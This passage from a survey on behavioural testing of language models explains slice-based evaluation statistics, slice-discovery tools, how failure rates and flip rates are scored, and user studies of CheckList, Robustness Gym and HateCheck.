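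| Length | Shorter: 88.14% | Longer: 85.29% | 2.85 |
| Phrase | Negation: 88.33% | Questions: 85.36% | 2.97 |
| Gender | Pronouns for women: 87.95% | Pronouns for men: 85.96% | 1.99 |

Some of these gaps could be due to which examples happened to fall in each slice. The part of MultiNLI that Gui and colleagues used has about 9,800 examples, so each 20% slice has about 1,970. If a model's accuracy p is near 86% on both slices and each has n examples, the standard error of the difference is:

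√(2p(1 − p)/n) = √(2 × 0.86 × 0.14/1,970) ≈ 0.011, or 1.1 percentage points

Differences due to chance usually stay within two standard errors, which is about 2.2 points here. For a single model, a gap of 0.6 points is therefore noise, but a gap of 2.9 points probably isn't. BERT-base did 1.8 points better on the more fluent texts, which is within the range of chance.

Averaging over eight models has limited benefit because all eight answered the same examples. If one slice happens to contain unusually hard pairs, most of the models will get them wrong. The standard error of the averaged gap is between 0.4 points, if the models' errors are unrelated, and 1.1 points, if they all make the same errors. The length gap is large enough to be convincing at either figure, but the fluency gap is unconvincing even at 0.4. The length gap also appears in all eight models, if we correct an apparent misprint.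 Gui and colleagues' table gives XLNet-base 87.45% on the longer texts, but their average is correct only if the figure is 84.75%.

The calculation doesn't apply to the other two rows, because a phrase or gender slice contains only the examples that match its words, which could be far fewer than 1,970. With 300 examples in each slice, the standard error would be 2.8 points, and the gap between negation and questions would be little evidence of a real difference.

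### Searching through many slices

A tester who checks enough slices will find a weak one by luck. Suppose that the tester flags any slice whose score would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. If the model has no real weak spots and the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false finding among m slices is:

1 − 0.95^m

For 20 slices this is 64%. With 172, the number that Goel and colleagues tried in a case study with an industry team, the tester should expect eight or nine false findings. (They reported 12 weak slices, with drops of up to 18%. A drop that large is unlikely to be luck unless the slice was small.)

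The weakest slice in a search also tends to look weaker than it is, because the tester picked it for its extreme score. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, give an example from LongBench v2, a benchmark of questions about long documents. They ran Claude Haiku 4.5 on 115 of the questions and compared its error rates across 34 yes/no properties, such as whether the context was long. In the questions used for the search, 20 properties showed a difference of at least 10 percentage points, but only one of these, a high density of named entities, was statistically significant at the 5% level. The model's error rate was 36 points lower on questions with this property. In the questions they had kept aside, the difference was 5 points.

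The usual remedy is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. The tester puts the p-values of all L slices in order, from smallest to largest, and chooses a limit q. The procedure finds the largest rank r for which

p₍ᵣ₎ ≤ q × r/L

and reports the first r slices. The named-entity property had the smallest p-value of the 34, 0.00825. With q at 10%, it needed to be below 0.10 × 1/34, or about 0.003, so the procedure would not have reported it.

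Repantis and colleagues propose a different check, called JANUS. For each property, it calculates the error rate on examples that have the property minus the rate on those that don't. It then shuffles the yes/no labels among the examples to create *decoys*, properties that can be related to the model's errors only by chance. Suppose that R of the L real properties and D of the K decoys show a difference of at least τ. Then:

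estimated share of false findings at τ = (L/K) × D/R

For instance, with 10 properties and 200 decoys, if 6 properties and 12 decoys reach the threshold, the estimate is (10/200) × 12/6, or 10%. JANUS uses the lowest threshold that keeps the estimate at or below 10%. It then checks the properties that reach this threshold on held-out examples, where the same group must still do worse by at least 10 points.

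However, the standard correction, Benjamini–Hochberg, seems to be the better choice. When Repantis and colleagues shuffled the model's errors so that any finding would be false, JANUS confirmed at least one property in 8.5% of the LongBench simulations. Benjamini–Hochberg with the same held-out check did so in 1.4%.

Strict checks also miss real weaknesses when the dataset is small. In simulations with 80 examples for the search and 80 for the check, JANUS confirmed a true 15-point difference in less than 10% of runs, and it reached 80% only when the difference was about 36 points. A small audit that finds no weak slices is therefore poor evidence that the model has none.

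### Why a slice is weak

A gap that passes these checks may still have nothing to do with the property that defines the slice. Gui and colleagues plausibly attribute the lower scores on long texts to the more complex context the model has to encode, but long texts may also have rarer words or come from different sources, and sorting by length cannot separate these causes. They also conclude that the models handle negation better than questions, but a model can do well on real sentences with negation because other words indicate the answer, as with the film reviews in SST-2. The gender result is even harder to interpret because the models did better on texts with pronouns for women, yet in a separate test, replacing the names in texts with female ones lowered accuracy by roughly 10%.

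Repantis and colleagues' own test data contain a clear case of a misleading slice. They tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 160 questions that required it to find a project's code in a set of linked tables. Half of the questions took one lookup and half took three. The model got 7.5% of the one-lookup questions wrong and 65% of the three-lookup questions. JANUS correctly confirmed the number of lookups as a weakness. It also confirmed the slice of three-lookup questions in which the tables appeared as running text instead of separate rows. The error rate in that slice was 57.5%, which is higher than the 29.2% on all other questions but lower than the 65% on three-lookup questions overall.

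The slice looked weak because most of the questions outside it needed only one lookup. The published figures imply that the model got 72.5% of the three-lookup questions wrong when the tables had ordinary rows, so it did better with running text. A developer who saw only the result for the slice might try to fix the formatting. To learn how formatting affects the model, the developer has to compare questions with the same number of lookups.

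Errudite, software built by Wu and colleagues, lets users test a suspected cause of errors by editing the text. Their main example is BiDAF, a 2016 model that answers questions by picking out words from a passage. When asked who created the 2005 theme for *Doctor Who*, it chose John Debney, who had arranged the 1996 version, instead of Murray Gold. Four of the ten participants in their study suspected that the model often made this kind of error because the passage contained another name or number of the right type. A query found 192 errors that fit this pattern, 5.7% of the total, which seemed to support their suspicion.

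BiDAF gave exactly the right answer to 80% of the questions whose answer was a name, date or other entity. It still got 79% right when the passage contained another entity of the same type, which could act as a distractor. Passages with a possible distractor were therefore not a weak slice, but nobody could have seen this by looking only at the errors.

Wu and colleagues then replaced the wrong answer with "#" in each of the 192 passages and ran the model again. It answered 48% of the questions correctly and chose a different wrong answer for 29%. For the remaining 23%, it picked the same place in the text, even though the name or number was gone. The distractor had probably caused about half of the original errors, and something else caused the rest. The edit is a transformation like those in TextFlint, but here the tester uses it to explain known failures.

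### Slices that nobody thought of

All of these methods require someone to think of the property first. *Slice discovery* software instead looks for groups of similar examples on which the model does badly. A person or another model then identifies what the examples in each group have in common.

In *Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) look for weak subpopulations, or slices, in images and medical recordings. They convert each example into an embedding, a list of numbers, using a model that also embeds text, so that a photo and a matching description have similar embeddings. Their software groups examples that have similar embeddings, labels and predictions, then finds phrases whose embeddings are close to the group's. They tested it on 1,235 cases in which they knew the weak slice. The slice was rare in the training data, lacked a feature that the model had learned to rely on,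 or had many wrong labels, in which case the model may be right where it is marked wrong. Domino found 36% of the slices, compared with at most 23% for earlier methods, and produced the exact name of the slice in 35% of cases.

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people could draw correct conclusions from such groups. They showed 15 computer science students groups of 20 photos and asked them to describe where an object-recognition model was weak. Some groups came from Domino, some from a similar tool, PlaneSpot, and some were random selections of the model's failures. The researchers then collected photos that matched each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if this accuracy was more than 20 points below the model's average for that type of object.

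| Source of the photos | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random failures | 35% |

Only Domino was significantly better than random failures. More worryingly, a description that fitted most of the photos was no more likely to be correct. Of the descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photos, 60% were correct, about the same as for the two tools overall. The software looks for failures, so it can group 20 that look alike even if the model handles most photos of that kind, which is the same problem as with BiDAF's distractors. Three students described each group, and for 75% of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, at least one disagreed with the others. Passages of text would probably be even harder to describe, since a reader can't take in 20 of them at a glance.

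Newer methods for text have a language model write the descriptions. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to identify the skill each question in a benchmark requires. The software converts these answers into embeddings, clusters them, and repeatedly divides the clusters to build a tree that runs from broad skills to single questions. A language model then names each branch. On MATH, a set of competition problems, GPT-4o mini got 75.1% of the questions on combinations and arrangements right but only 49.1% of those on geometry with trigonometry.

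The software reports a branch as weak if the model's accuracy on it is significantly below a threshold the user sets. With a threshold of 70%, for example, a branch with 10 correct answers out of 20 would just qualify at the 5% level. All the larger sub-branches must also be weak, so that the software doesn't report "algebra" when the problem is only with abstract algebra. Zeng and colleagues don't correct for the number of branches tested, and leave users to allow for this when choosing the threshold. They do check the descriptions against separate test questions, much as Johnson and colleagues did with photos, but a language model decides which questions match. On MATH and on a set of real chatbot conversations, their descriptions identified weak areas more precisely than those from two earlier methods.

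Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BehaviorBox*, look for kinds of text that one language model predicts better than another. For each word in a large collection, they combine an embedding of the word in its context with the probability each model gave it. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, breaks these numbers down into 3,000 features, each active for only a few words. The software keeps the features on which the two models differ clearly, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet describes what the words in each have in common. One feature, for example, covered "were" in phrases like "if you were". The method found differences even between models with nearly the same overall perplexity, but Tjuatja and Neubig had to rewrite some descriptions and discard others, and they judged the results mainly by reading them. They see the method as a source of ideas that a tester can check with a tool such as CheckList.

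Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, keep a person involved throughout. Their software selects errors that may belong together and shows them to an annotator, who judges whether they are the same kind of mistake. They tested it on toxic comments, where a slice might be comments about one demographic group. Selecting the errors whose grouping was most uncertain worked best, and on several slices it came close to the accuracy of full labelling with 2–10% of the labels. People had already defined these slices, so the experiment shows that the method can recover a known group with few labels, but it doesn't test whether the method can find an unknown one.

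## How are the results scored and reported?

The basic result of a behavioural test is its failure rate, the share of cases on which the model does not behave as expected. A suite can contain dozens of tests, so the toolkits also have to arrange the results to show developers where a model is weak.

### What the user receives

CheckList reports a failure rate for each test, along with examples of the failures. These are three of the tests that Ribeiro and colleagues ran on sentiment models:

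| Test | Google | Amazon | RoBERTa | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated negative statement (MFT) | 54.2% | 29.4% | 2.6% | "The food is not poor" should be positive or neutral |
| Two neighbouring letters swapped (INV) | 10.2% | 10.4% | 3.8% | "no thanks" → "no thakns" |
| Question answered with "no" (MFT) | 90.8% | 81.6% | 54.8% | "Do I think the pilot was fantastic? No." should be negative |

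There is no overall score. The examples let developers check whether the expected answers make sense. In the published results, "Do I think that airline was exceptional? Yes." is labelled "negative", which is clearly wrong, but a reader who saw only the failure rates would have had no reason to suspect a mistake. BERT failed only 3.6% of the cases in that test, so the mistake is probably in the table and not in the test.

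Robustness Gym produces a standard report that researchers can put in the appendix of a paper. Goel and colleagues wanted to make such reports routine. In September 2020, only 6% of the 3,301 models they looked at on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, came with any information about evaluation. Each row of the report covers one subpopulation, transformation, attack or separate test set. Besides the scores, the report gives the distribution of the model's predictions, which can reveal a lean towards one label that accuracy alone would not show. In their example, a BERT model for natural language inference had low accuracy on text with keyboard typos, and the distribution showed that it was answering "contradiction" far more often than either of the other two labels.

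TextFlint compares a model's scores before and after each transformation. Its report analyses how the model handles lexis (words), syntax and semantics, and has three charts: an overview of linguistic abilities, a chart of the transformations grouped by the aspect of language they alter, and a bar chart with a result for every transformation. The groups are only a rough guide to the cause of a failure. For instance, the RevTgt transformation reverses a reviewer's opinion of the target. Gui and colleagues discuss it under syntax, but a model can fail it just by judging the sentiment of the whole sentence.

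The "before" score can differ between transformations. Ten models averaged 86.8% on the original versions of the restaurant reviews that RevTgt altered, and 31.2% on the altered versions. For RevNon, which reverses the other opinions, the averages were 87.8% and 67.7%. RevNon's "before" score appears to cover only the 582 reviews that it could alter. This is the right comparison, because part of the drop could otherwise come from a difference between the two sets of reviews.

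### Rules for counting a failure

CheckList counts an invariance failure only if the label changes and the probability shifts by more than 0.1, so a tiny shift across the boundary between two labels is not a failure. The boundaries are also a choice. To get neutral answers from BERT and RoBERTa, Ribeiro and colleagues treated a probability of "positive" between 1/3 and 2/3 as neutral. Together, the two rules give results like these:

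| Probability of "positive" | Label | Shift | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.68 → 0.64 | positive → neutral | 0.04 | pass |
| 0.95 → 0.70 | positive → positive | 0.25 | pass |
| 0.70 → 0.55 | positive → neutral | 0.15 | failure |

The neutral band can raise or lower a failure rate. Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.4. With two labels its answer is "negative", but with the band it is "neutral". The band therefore makes the model pass on "The food is not poor", where the expected answer is positive or neutral, but fail on "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great", where the expected answer is negative.

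The failure rate also depends on the number of altered versions per case, because a single changed answer fails the whole case. If each version has an independent 5% chance of changing the answer, a case with ten versions has about a 40% chance of failing (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Two failure rates are therefore comparable only if the tests used the same number of versions per case.

When a model writes free text, the tester also has to decide what counts as the same answer. *Exact on Paper* (2026) measured the effects of shortcuts that make LLMs more efficient to run. Storing some of the model's intermediate results with less numerical precision altered 54% of the generated texts, but changed whether the answer was right in only 3.4% of cases. A test that required identical text would therefore have produced about 16 times as many failures as one that checked whether the answer had changed from right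 to wrong or vice versa.

Free-text responses need their own grading rules. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) instructs its LLM grader to consider only the final answer in a response and ignore any earlier answers that were dropped. If the response ends with conflicting answers, the grader records "None" and marks it incorrect. A grader that accepted the first answer it found could score the same responses quite differently.

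### Answer flips and net accuracy

A transformation can turn wrong answers into right ones as well as the reverse. If r answers out of n go from wrong to right and w go from right to wrong, then:

net change in accuracy = (r − w)/n

flip rate = (r + w)/n

Mean accuracy hides instability because r and w cancel out. For example, when Tran swapped easily confused words, around fifty answers flipped for each model, but accuracy barely changed. Random sampling did not cause these flips, because Tran kept the answer choices fixed and recorded which one the model ranked highest.

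*Exact on Paper* separately counts the answers that the low-precision shortcut changed from wrong to right (63) and from right to wrong (61). McNemar's test, the standard way to check whether these two counts differ by more than chance, gave a p-value of 0.93. That is good evidence that the shortcut has little effect on accuracy, but the test doesn't measure how many answers changed in total. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have approved all eleven configurations in the study.

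Comparing results question by question also makes small changes in accuracy easier to detect, as *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out. Suppose a model scores about 80% on 1,000 questions both before and after a transformation, and 50 answers switch between right and wrong. If the tester treats the scores as coming from separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2/1,000), or 1.8 percentage points. If the tester pairs the answers, it is about √(0.05/1,000), or 0.7 points, because questions with unchanged results add no noise.

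A model that is consistently wrong can have a low flip rate, just as it can pass an invariance test, so testers should report accuracy and the flip rate together. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) studied flips caused by reordering the options in multiple-choice questions. More accurate models flipped much less, with a rank correlation of −0.95 between accuracy and flip rate. Flips were concentrated on questions where the model's two leading options had nearly equal probabilities, even among questions it got wrong in every order. Many flips may therefore occur on questions where almost any change could alter the answer.

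### Separating difficulty from wording

With more than two versions of each question, a tester needs a way to summarise how often the results change. For Brittlebench, Romanou and colleagues use the variance of correctness. Let Y be 1 if the model answers a question correctly under a given wording, and 0 otherwise. Then:

Var(Y) = V_item + V_prompt

V_item is the variance of the questions' average scores, which is high when some questions are consistently easy and others consistently hard. V_prompt measures how much the score on a single question varies between wordings, averaged over all the questions. The brittleness score is the share of the total that comes from wording:

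brittleness = V_prompt / Var(Y)

For example, suppose a model answers four questions under four wordings:

| Question | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Average | Variance across wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | | |

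The overall average is 0.5, so:

V_item = [(1 − 0.5)² + (0 − 0.5)² + 0 + 0]/4 = 0.125

V_prompt = (0 + 0 + 0.25 + 0.25)/4 = 0.125

brittleness = 0.125/0.25 = 0.5

Accuracy is 50% under every wording, so it doesn't show that half of the questions are unstable. Accuracy would also be 50% if the model always answered A and C correctly and always failed B and D, but brittleness would then be 0.

V_prompt is closely related to the flip rate. If a tester picks a question and then draws two wordings at random (possibly the same one twice), the chance that one result is right and the other wrong is exactly twice V_prompt, or 25% in this example.

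The brittleness score is harder to interpret because it is a ratio. Suppose a model answers 96 of 100 questions correctly under every wording and the other four correctly half the time. Its accuracy is 98%, so the total variance is 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0196. V_prompt is 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01, so brittleness is 0.01 / 0.0196 = 0.51. This is slightly higher than in the example above, although only 4% of the questions are unstable, compared with 50% there. Romanou and colleagues found that wording accounts for more than half of the variance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and suggest that this is because many models have reached similar levels on it. A reader needs V_prompt as well as the ratio to tell a fragile model from one that has few errors left.

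Romanou and colleagues score a model on several benchmarks by adding up V_prompt over the benchmarks and dividing by the sum of the total variances. Benchmarks on which the model is right about half the time therefore count most. A benchmark with 50% accuracy has a variance of 0.25, about five times that of one with 95% accuracy. The method also ignores a change from one wrong answer to another, which an invariance test would count as a failure.

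### Models with random outputs

Many LLMs choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. A full decomposition would have a third part for this variation, but estimating it requires several runs of each wording. Romanou and colleagues ran each wording once, so their measure of brittleness includes random variation, and they describe V_prompt as an upper bound on the effect of wording. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering a question correctly, however it is phrased. With one run for each of many wordings, the variance attributed to wording would be about 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, although wording has no effect.

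Claude Opus 4.5 was run at temperature 0, which makes a model choose the most likely next word and should reduce variation between runs. But the way a server handles requests can also affect the answers. In *Exact on Paper*, about 1.7% of graded answers flipped when the same requests ran in a different order.

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, propose comparing many answers to each prompt instead of one. Their procedure has four steps:

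1. Run the original prompt k times and the altered prompt k times.
2. Convert each answer into an embedding. Calculate the similarity between every two answers to the original prompt, then between each of those answers and each answer to the altered prompt.
3. Measure how far apart these two sets of similarities are. Rauba and colleagues use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they differ.
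4. Shuffle all 2k answers, split them at random into two groups of k, and calculate the distance again. Repeat this B times.

If the alteration has no effect, it doesn't matter which prompt an answer came from, so the real distance should look like the shuffled ones. The p-value is:

p = (1 + number of shuffles with a distance at least as large as the real one)/(1 + B)

The shuffles reuse the same answers, so they need no further queries to the model. Rauba and colleagues shuffle the answers rather than the similarities because each answer contributes to many similarities, so the similarities are not independent.

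Rauba and colleagues tried this on a healthcare question by adding an instruction to act in a particular role. For GPT-4, the doctor role gave a distance of 0.22, which was not significant, while the comedian role gave 0.32, with a p-value below 0.001. The shuffles are necessary because two small samples will differ somewhat even when the prompts are equivalent, so a distance like 0.22 can arise by chance. Across eight roles and nine models, 18 of the 72 results were significant at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce three or four. To limit false findings, they suggest the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests.

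A significant result means that the answers changed, but they may have improved. If the result is not significant, the test detected no change in similarity, but it may have missed a real effect because there were few samples or because embeddings may not separate two recommendations that differ by a single "not". If the model's answers are labels, comparing how often each label occurs would be simpler and safer.

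The method can also combine the ideas behind invariance and directional tests. Rauba and colleagues gave models descriptions of patients and changed either a detail that should not affect the recommendation, such as the name, or one that should, such as the cholesterol level. They compared how often the test detected a change in each case. The best model depended on how many unwanted changes they would accept. It was Phi-3 with a limit of 1% and Mistral-7B with a limit of 5%.

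An effect larger than random variation may still have little to do with what the tester meant to study. *Compared to What?* (2026) tested changes to the text of 100 medical cases. Two of these changes, called "uncertain" and "colorful", altered both models' answers more than repeated sampling did on all three triage tasks. The study then used ordinary paraphrases as a stricter baseline, and some effects that had exceeded sampling noise were no larger than those of a paraphrase. These effects show that the model is sensitive to wording, but not that it responds to the particular feature the change was meant to alter.

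### Worst-case and average scores

Brittlebench sorts its transformations into groups. For each group, its main results give the largest drop and the range between the best and worst transformations, but not the mean drop. The detailed results for Claude Opus 4.5, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks, show how much this choice matters:

| Group | Drop for each transformation (points) | Largest drop | Mean drop |
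|---|---|---|---|
| Word-level edits | 6.49, 4.56, 4.28, 1.92, 1.90, 0.19 | 6.49 | 3.22 |
| Padding around the prompt | 1.87, −1.00, −1.46 | 1.87 | −0.20 |

Judged by the largest drop, padding appears to lower the model's score by almost two points, but on average the model scored slightly higher with padding than without. The largest drop is still useful to a developer who wants to know the worst case, but it tends to grow with the number of transformations in the group. If no transformation had any real effect and each result had a random error with a standard deviation of one point, the largest drop would average about 0.85 points in a group of three and 1.27 in a group of six.

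Romanou and colleagues computed their published confidence intervals by resampling the six benchmarks 10,000 times. The intervals show how much the results depend on the choice of benchmarks, but not how much the results would vary between runs.

Tan and colleagues' worst-case score is stricter because a question counts as correct only if the model gets it right under every wording. In the four-question example, every wording has an accuracy of 50%, but the model gets only question A right under all of them, so its worst-case score is 25%. Brittlebench's drop is less strict because it is based on the transformation with the lowest overall score rather than the worst wording of each question.

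### Averages over unequal tests

TextFlint's results for name detection show how much an average depends on which tests are in the suite. Gui and colleagues applied five transformations to a set of news articles and measured F1, a score that falls when a model misses names or reports false ones. Joining several texts together lowered F1 by an average of 1.6 points across ten models, while replacing names with names from a different category lowered it by 46.8 points. The mean drop over all five transformations is 22.0 points, or 15.9 without the most damaging one.

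Neither figure estimates how much worse the models would do in real use. An average could do that only if each kind of change were about as common in the suite as in users' texts, but toolkit developers choose transformations for variety. A team that knows how common typos or unfamiliar names are in its own data could weight the tests accordingly.

An average can also hide a difference that matters for choosing a model. Two of the BERT-based models that Gui and colleagues ran on restaurant reviews have almost the same mean accuracy over the three transformations, 67.1%:

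| Model | RevTgt | RevNon | AddDiff | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT+aspect | 62.6% | 57.0% | 81.6% | 67.1% |
| LCF-BERT | 53.5% | 61.1% | 86.8% | 67.1% |

BERT+aspect is nine points better when the opinion about the target changes, while LCF-BERT does better when the rest of the review changes. If we weight every case equally instead of every test, BERT+aspect comes out slightly ahead, 68.2% to 67.8%, because RevNon has fewer cases.

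Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, gives more weight to larger edits. The size m of an edit is the fraction of the character sequence that changed. If c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then:

stability = (sum of c × m)/(sum of m)

Suppose a model answers correctly after three edits of size 0.1 each but fails after one of size 0.7. Its accuracy is 75%, but its stability is 0.3/1.0, or 30%. Stability is informative if larger edits are harder, but the number of changed characters is a crude guide to difficulty, since a long, harmless addition has a larger m than a change to a few letters in a key word.

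Golsefid also arranges the tests for each kind of edit in five levels of severity and reports a *collapse point*, the lowest level at which accuracy falls below 80% of the model's score on unaltered questions. Tying the threshold to each model's own score makes strong and weak models easier to compare, but the choice of 80% is a matter of judgement. If a model scores 90% on the original questions and 88%, 80%, 74%, 71% and 60% at the five levels, its collapse point is level 4. With a threshold of 90%, it would be level 2. Golsefid also uses the accuracy at each level, from which readers can work out the collapse point for another threshold.

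## How do developers use the reports, and do they find more faults with them?

Developers can use a report to decide what to fix, then rerun the same tests on the next version of the model. It is harder to establish whether a toolkit helps them find more faults, because that requires a comparison with people who test without it. Ribeiro and colleagues ran one such comparison, a small one, in 2020. Most of the other evidence comes from case studies in which everyone used the tool.

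### Five hours with Microsoft's sentiment team

Ribeiro and colleagues invited the team behind Microsoft's commercial sentiment service to a session of about five hours. The team already tested its model thoroughly, using public benchmarks and its own test sets for problems such as negation and emojis, and it added new examples after fixing bugs that staff or customers had found. The researchers explained CheckList and helped with the programming, but withheld the tests they had already written.

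The team proposed roughly 30 tests, half of them minimum functionality tests, and had time to implement about 20. Many covered the same behaviours as the researchers' own tests, but some were new. One checked whether the model understood hashtags such as "#IHateYou", and another used implied negation, as in "I wish it was good". The team also suggested new capabilities to test, such as recognising complaints that depend on what a customer expects. "There was no AC" is a complaint only where people expect air conditioning.

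The team found many bugs it hadn't known about and planned to fix them in the next version. It also said it would make CheckList part of its development process. This is encouraging, since these were experienced testers working on a mature product. But there was no comparison group, and five hours of concentrated testing with expert help might have exposed new bugs with any method. Ribeiro also worked for Microsoft, in its research division, so this was not an independent trial.

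### The controlled study

For their second study, Ribeiro and colleagues recruited 18 people, eight from industry and ten from academia, who had at least the equivalent of a graduate course in NLP. Each had two hours, including time to read the instructions, to test a BERT model that detects duplicate questions on Quora. Six participants received no further guidance, six received a list of capabilities with short descriptions, and six received the list plus CheckList's templates and word suggestions. Because time was short, everyone wrote only minimum functionality tests.

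Participants then rated the failures from each test from 1 (not a bug) to 5 (no model with this bug should be in use). The bottom row of the table shows the number of tests rated 3 or higher, where 3 means "worth investigating and fixing".

| Average per participant | No guidance | List of capabilities | List and templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 ± 1.1 | 10.2 ± 1.8 | 13.5 ± 3.4 |
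| Cases per test | 7.3 ± 5.6 | 5.0 ± 1.2 | 198 ± 96 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 ± 0.7 | 7.5 ± 1.9 | 7.8 ± 1.1 |
| Bugs rated 3 or higher | 2.2 ± 1.2 | 5.5 ± 1.7 | 6.2 ± 0.9 |

The full method nearly tripled the number of bugs participants found, but a team could get most of that measured benefit from the list of capabilities alone, which accounts for 3.3 of the 4.0 extra bugs. Participants without the list mostly tested typos, vocabulary and synonyms. Templates multiplied the cases per test by about 40 but added only 0.7 bugs. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the standard error of that difference is √((1.7² + 0.9²)/6), or about 0.8, so the difference could easily be chance. The gain from the list is about four standard errors.

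The study may understate the value of templates, because the people using them had to learn a new tool within the two hours. It also left out invariance and directional tests.

Another weakness is that the bug count favours groups that write more tests, because two tests that expose the same fault count as two bugs. Dividing average bugs by average tests gives about 0.38 bugs per test without guidance, 0.54 with the list and 0.46 with templates. The list therefore seems to have helped people choose better tests as well as write more of them, but the templates did not raise the number of bugs per test any further.

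Participants also rated the bugs they found themselves, and someone who has just read that negation is an important capability may judge a failure on it more harshly. Ribeiro and colleagues asked a new person, who had written no tests, to rate the bugs again, and the totals were nearly identical. This is reassuring, though it is only one person's opinion.

The study's main limitations are that its groups were small and that CheckList's developers ran it. Only one of the 18 participants had worked with the Quora data before, so the results apply more to people new to a task than to a team that knows its model well. Because the comparison group had no guidance, the study can't show that CheckList's ten capabilities work better than some other list.

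### Three hours with Salesforce's sentiment team

Goel and colleagues tried Robustness Gym in a three-hour video session with a member of the team behind Salesforce's commercial sentiment model. The team had mainly relied on its own validation data and was most concerned about bias against identity groups. The model did no worse than average on texts containing any of nine identity-related words.

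The group then looked at topics, and performance fell by up to 18% on some of them. Simulated typing errors and paraphrases lowered performance by 6%, and it was 5% lower on a public sentiment dataset. Finally, the software produced a report for the rest of the team, and Goel and colleagues recommended extra training data for the weak areas.

The session shows that a broad check can be quick. The group tested 172 subpopulations on an ordinary laptop, and the largest drops were in an area that had not been the team's main concern. But some of the 12 weak subpopulations may have looked weak by chance, because the group tested so many. The team member rated Robustness Gym 5 out of 5 for ease of use and for the likelihood of adopting it. These ratings are weak evidence of usability, because one of the toolkit's developers operated the software throughout. Several of the developers also worked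 at Salesforce.

### One model, five sets of tests

A failure rate can depend heavily on who writes the tests. In *A Case Study of Efficacy and Challenges in Practical Human-in-Loop Evaluation*, Bhatt, Jain and colleagues (2021) applied CheckList to a Microsoft model that detects offensive content. They wrote guidelines on what counts as offensive and asked five people to create templates independently. Each wrote 18 to 25. The model failed 38.0% of the cases from one person's templates and 20.1% of those from another's.

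The differences were larger within single capabilities. The table shows the model's failure rates on three of the five sets. It gives a range where Bhatt and colleagues report subtypes separately.

| Capability | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults and stereotypes | 22.8–47.4% | 21.2% | 21.2% |
| Negation | 32.1–46.2% | 2.6% | 18.3% |
| Violence | 18.7% | 0.2% | 21.0% |
| Unsafe content, such as drugs or self-harm | 6.0% | 28.3% | no templates |
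| Typos and punctuation | 42.6–59.1% | 24.2% | 35.3% |

A developer with only the first person's tests would have prioritised negation and given little attention to unsafe content, while one with only the second person's tests would have done the opposite. Both sets found real differences between capabilities, but neither reliably showed the model's overall weaknesses. Teams should therefore have several people write tests for each capability before deciding what to fix.

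This makes testing take more work. One person needed between half a working day and two days to write a complete set of templates. The writers had graduate-level knowledge of NLP but still found it difficult to start from scratch. They had to build lists of offensive vocabulary, and they couldn't see the model's answers as they worked, so they didn't know which templates were exposing faults. Bhatt and colleagues suggest that software should propose templates for people to check, an approach AdaTest later used for individual tests.

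They also found no clear point at which to stop testing. If a set of templates reveals no bugs, the model may be good or the templates may be easy, and a template that is hard for one model may be easy for another.

The tests also could not catch a model that labelled every text offensive, because Bhatt and colleagues asked only for offensive examples. They worried more about models missing offensive content than about them flagging harmless content.

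### HateCheck: a suite for content moderation

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck*, a suite that tests for both kinds of mistake. To decide what to include, they reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 people at 16 British, German and American non-profit organisations that work on online hate. Few of them had a technical background, but most had been targets of online hate. Several complained that moderation software flags people who quote a hateful post to condemn it, so the suite tests for this.

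The researchers began with 59 candidate functionalities and kept 29. They left out humour, for example, because people disagree about whether a joke is hateful. Eighteen of the 29 cover hateful text, such as threats and slurs with altered spelling. The other 11 cover harmless text that resembles it, such as "I love immigrants", which differs by one word from the hateful "I hate immigrants". Most cases come from templates that insert the names of seven groups, so developers can directly compare how well a model protects each group.

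Ten trained annotators then checked the suite, with five labelling each case. Röttger and colleagues removed every case on which fewer than four of the five agreed with the intended label, along with all other cases from the same templates. This left 3,728 of the original 3,901 cases.

They tested two BERT models, each trained on a different set of labelled tweets, and two commercial services, Google Jigsaw's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. The table shows the percentage of cases each one labelled correctly.

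| Cases | BERT (25,000 tweets) | BERT (100,000 tweets) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hateful cases | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |
| All harmless cases | 36.0 | 48.5 | 48.2 | 86.6 |
| Negated hate, such as "No Muslim deserves to die" | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Hate quoted in order to condemn it | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Slurs reclaimed by the group they target | 39.5 | 33.3 | 28.4 | 18.5 |

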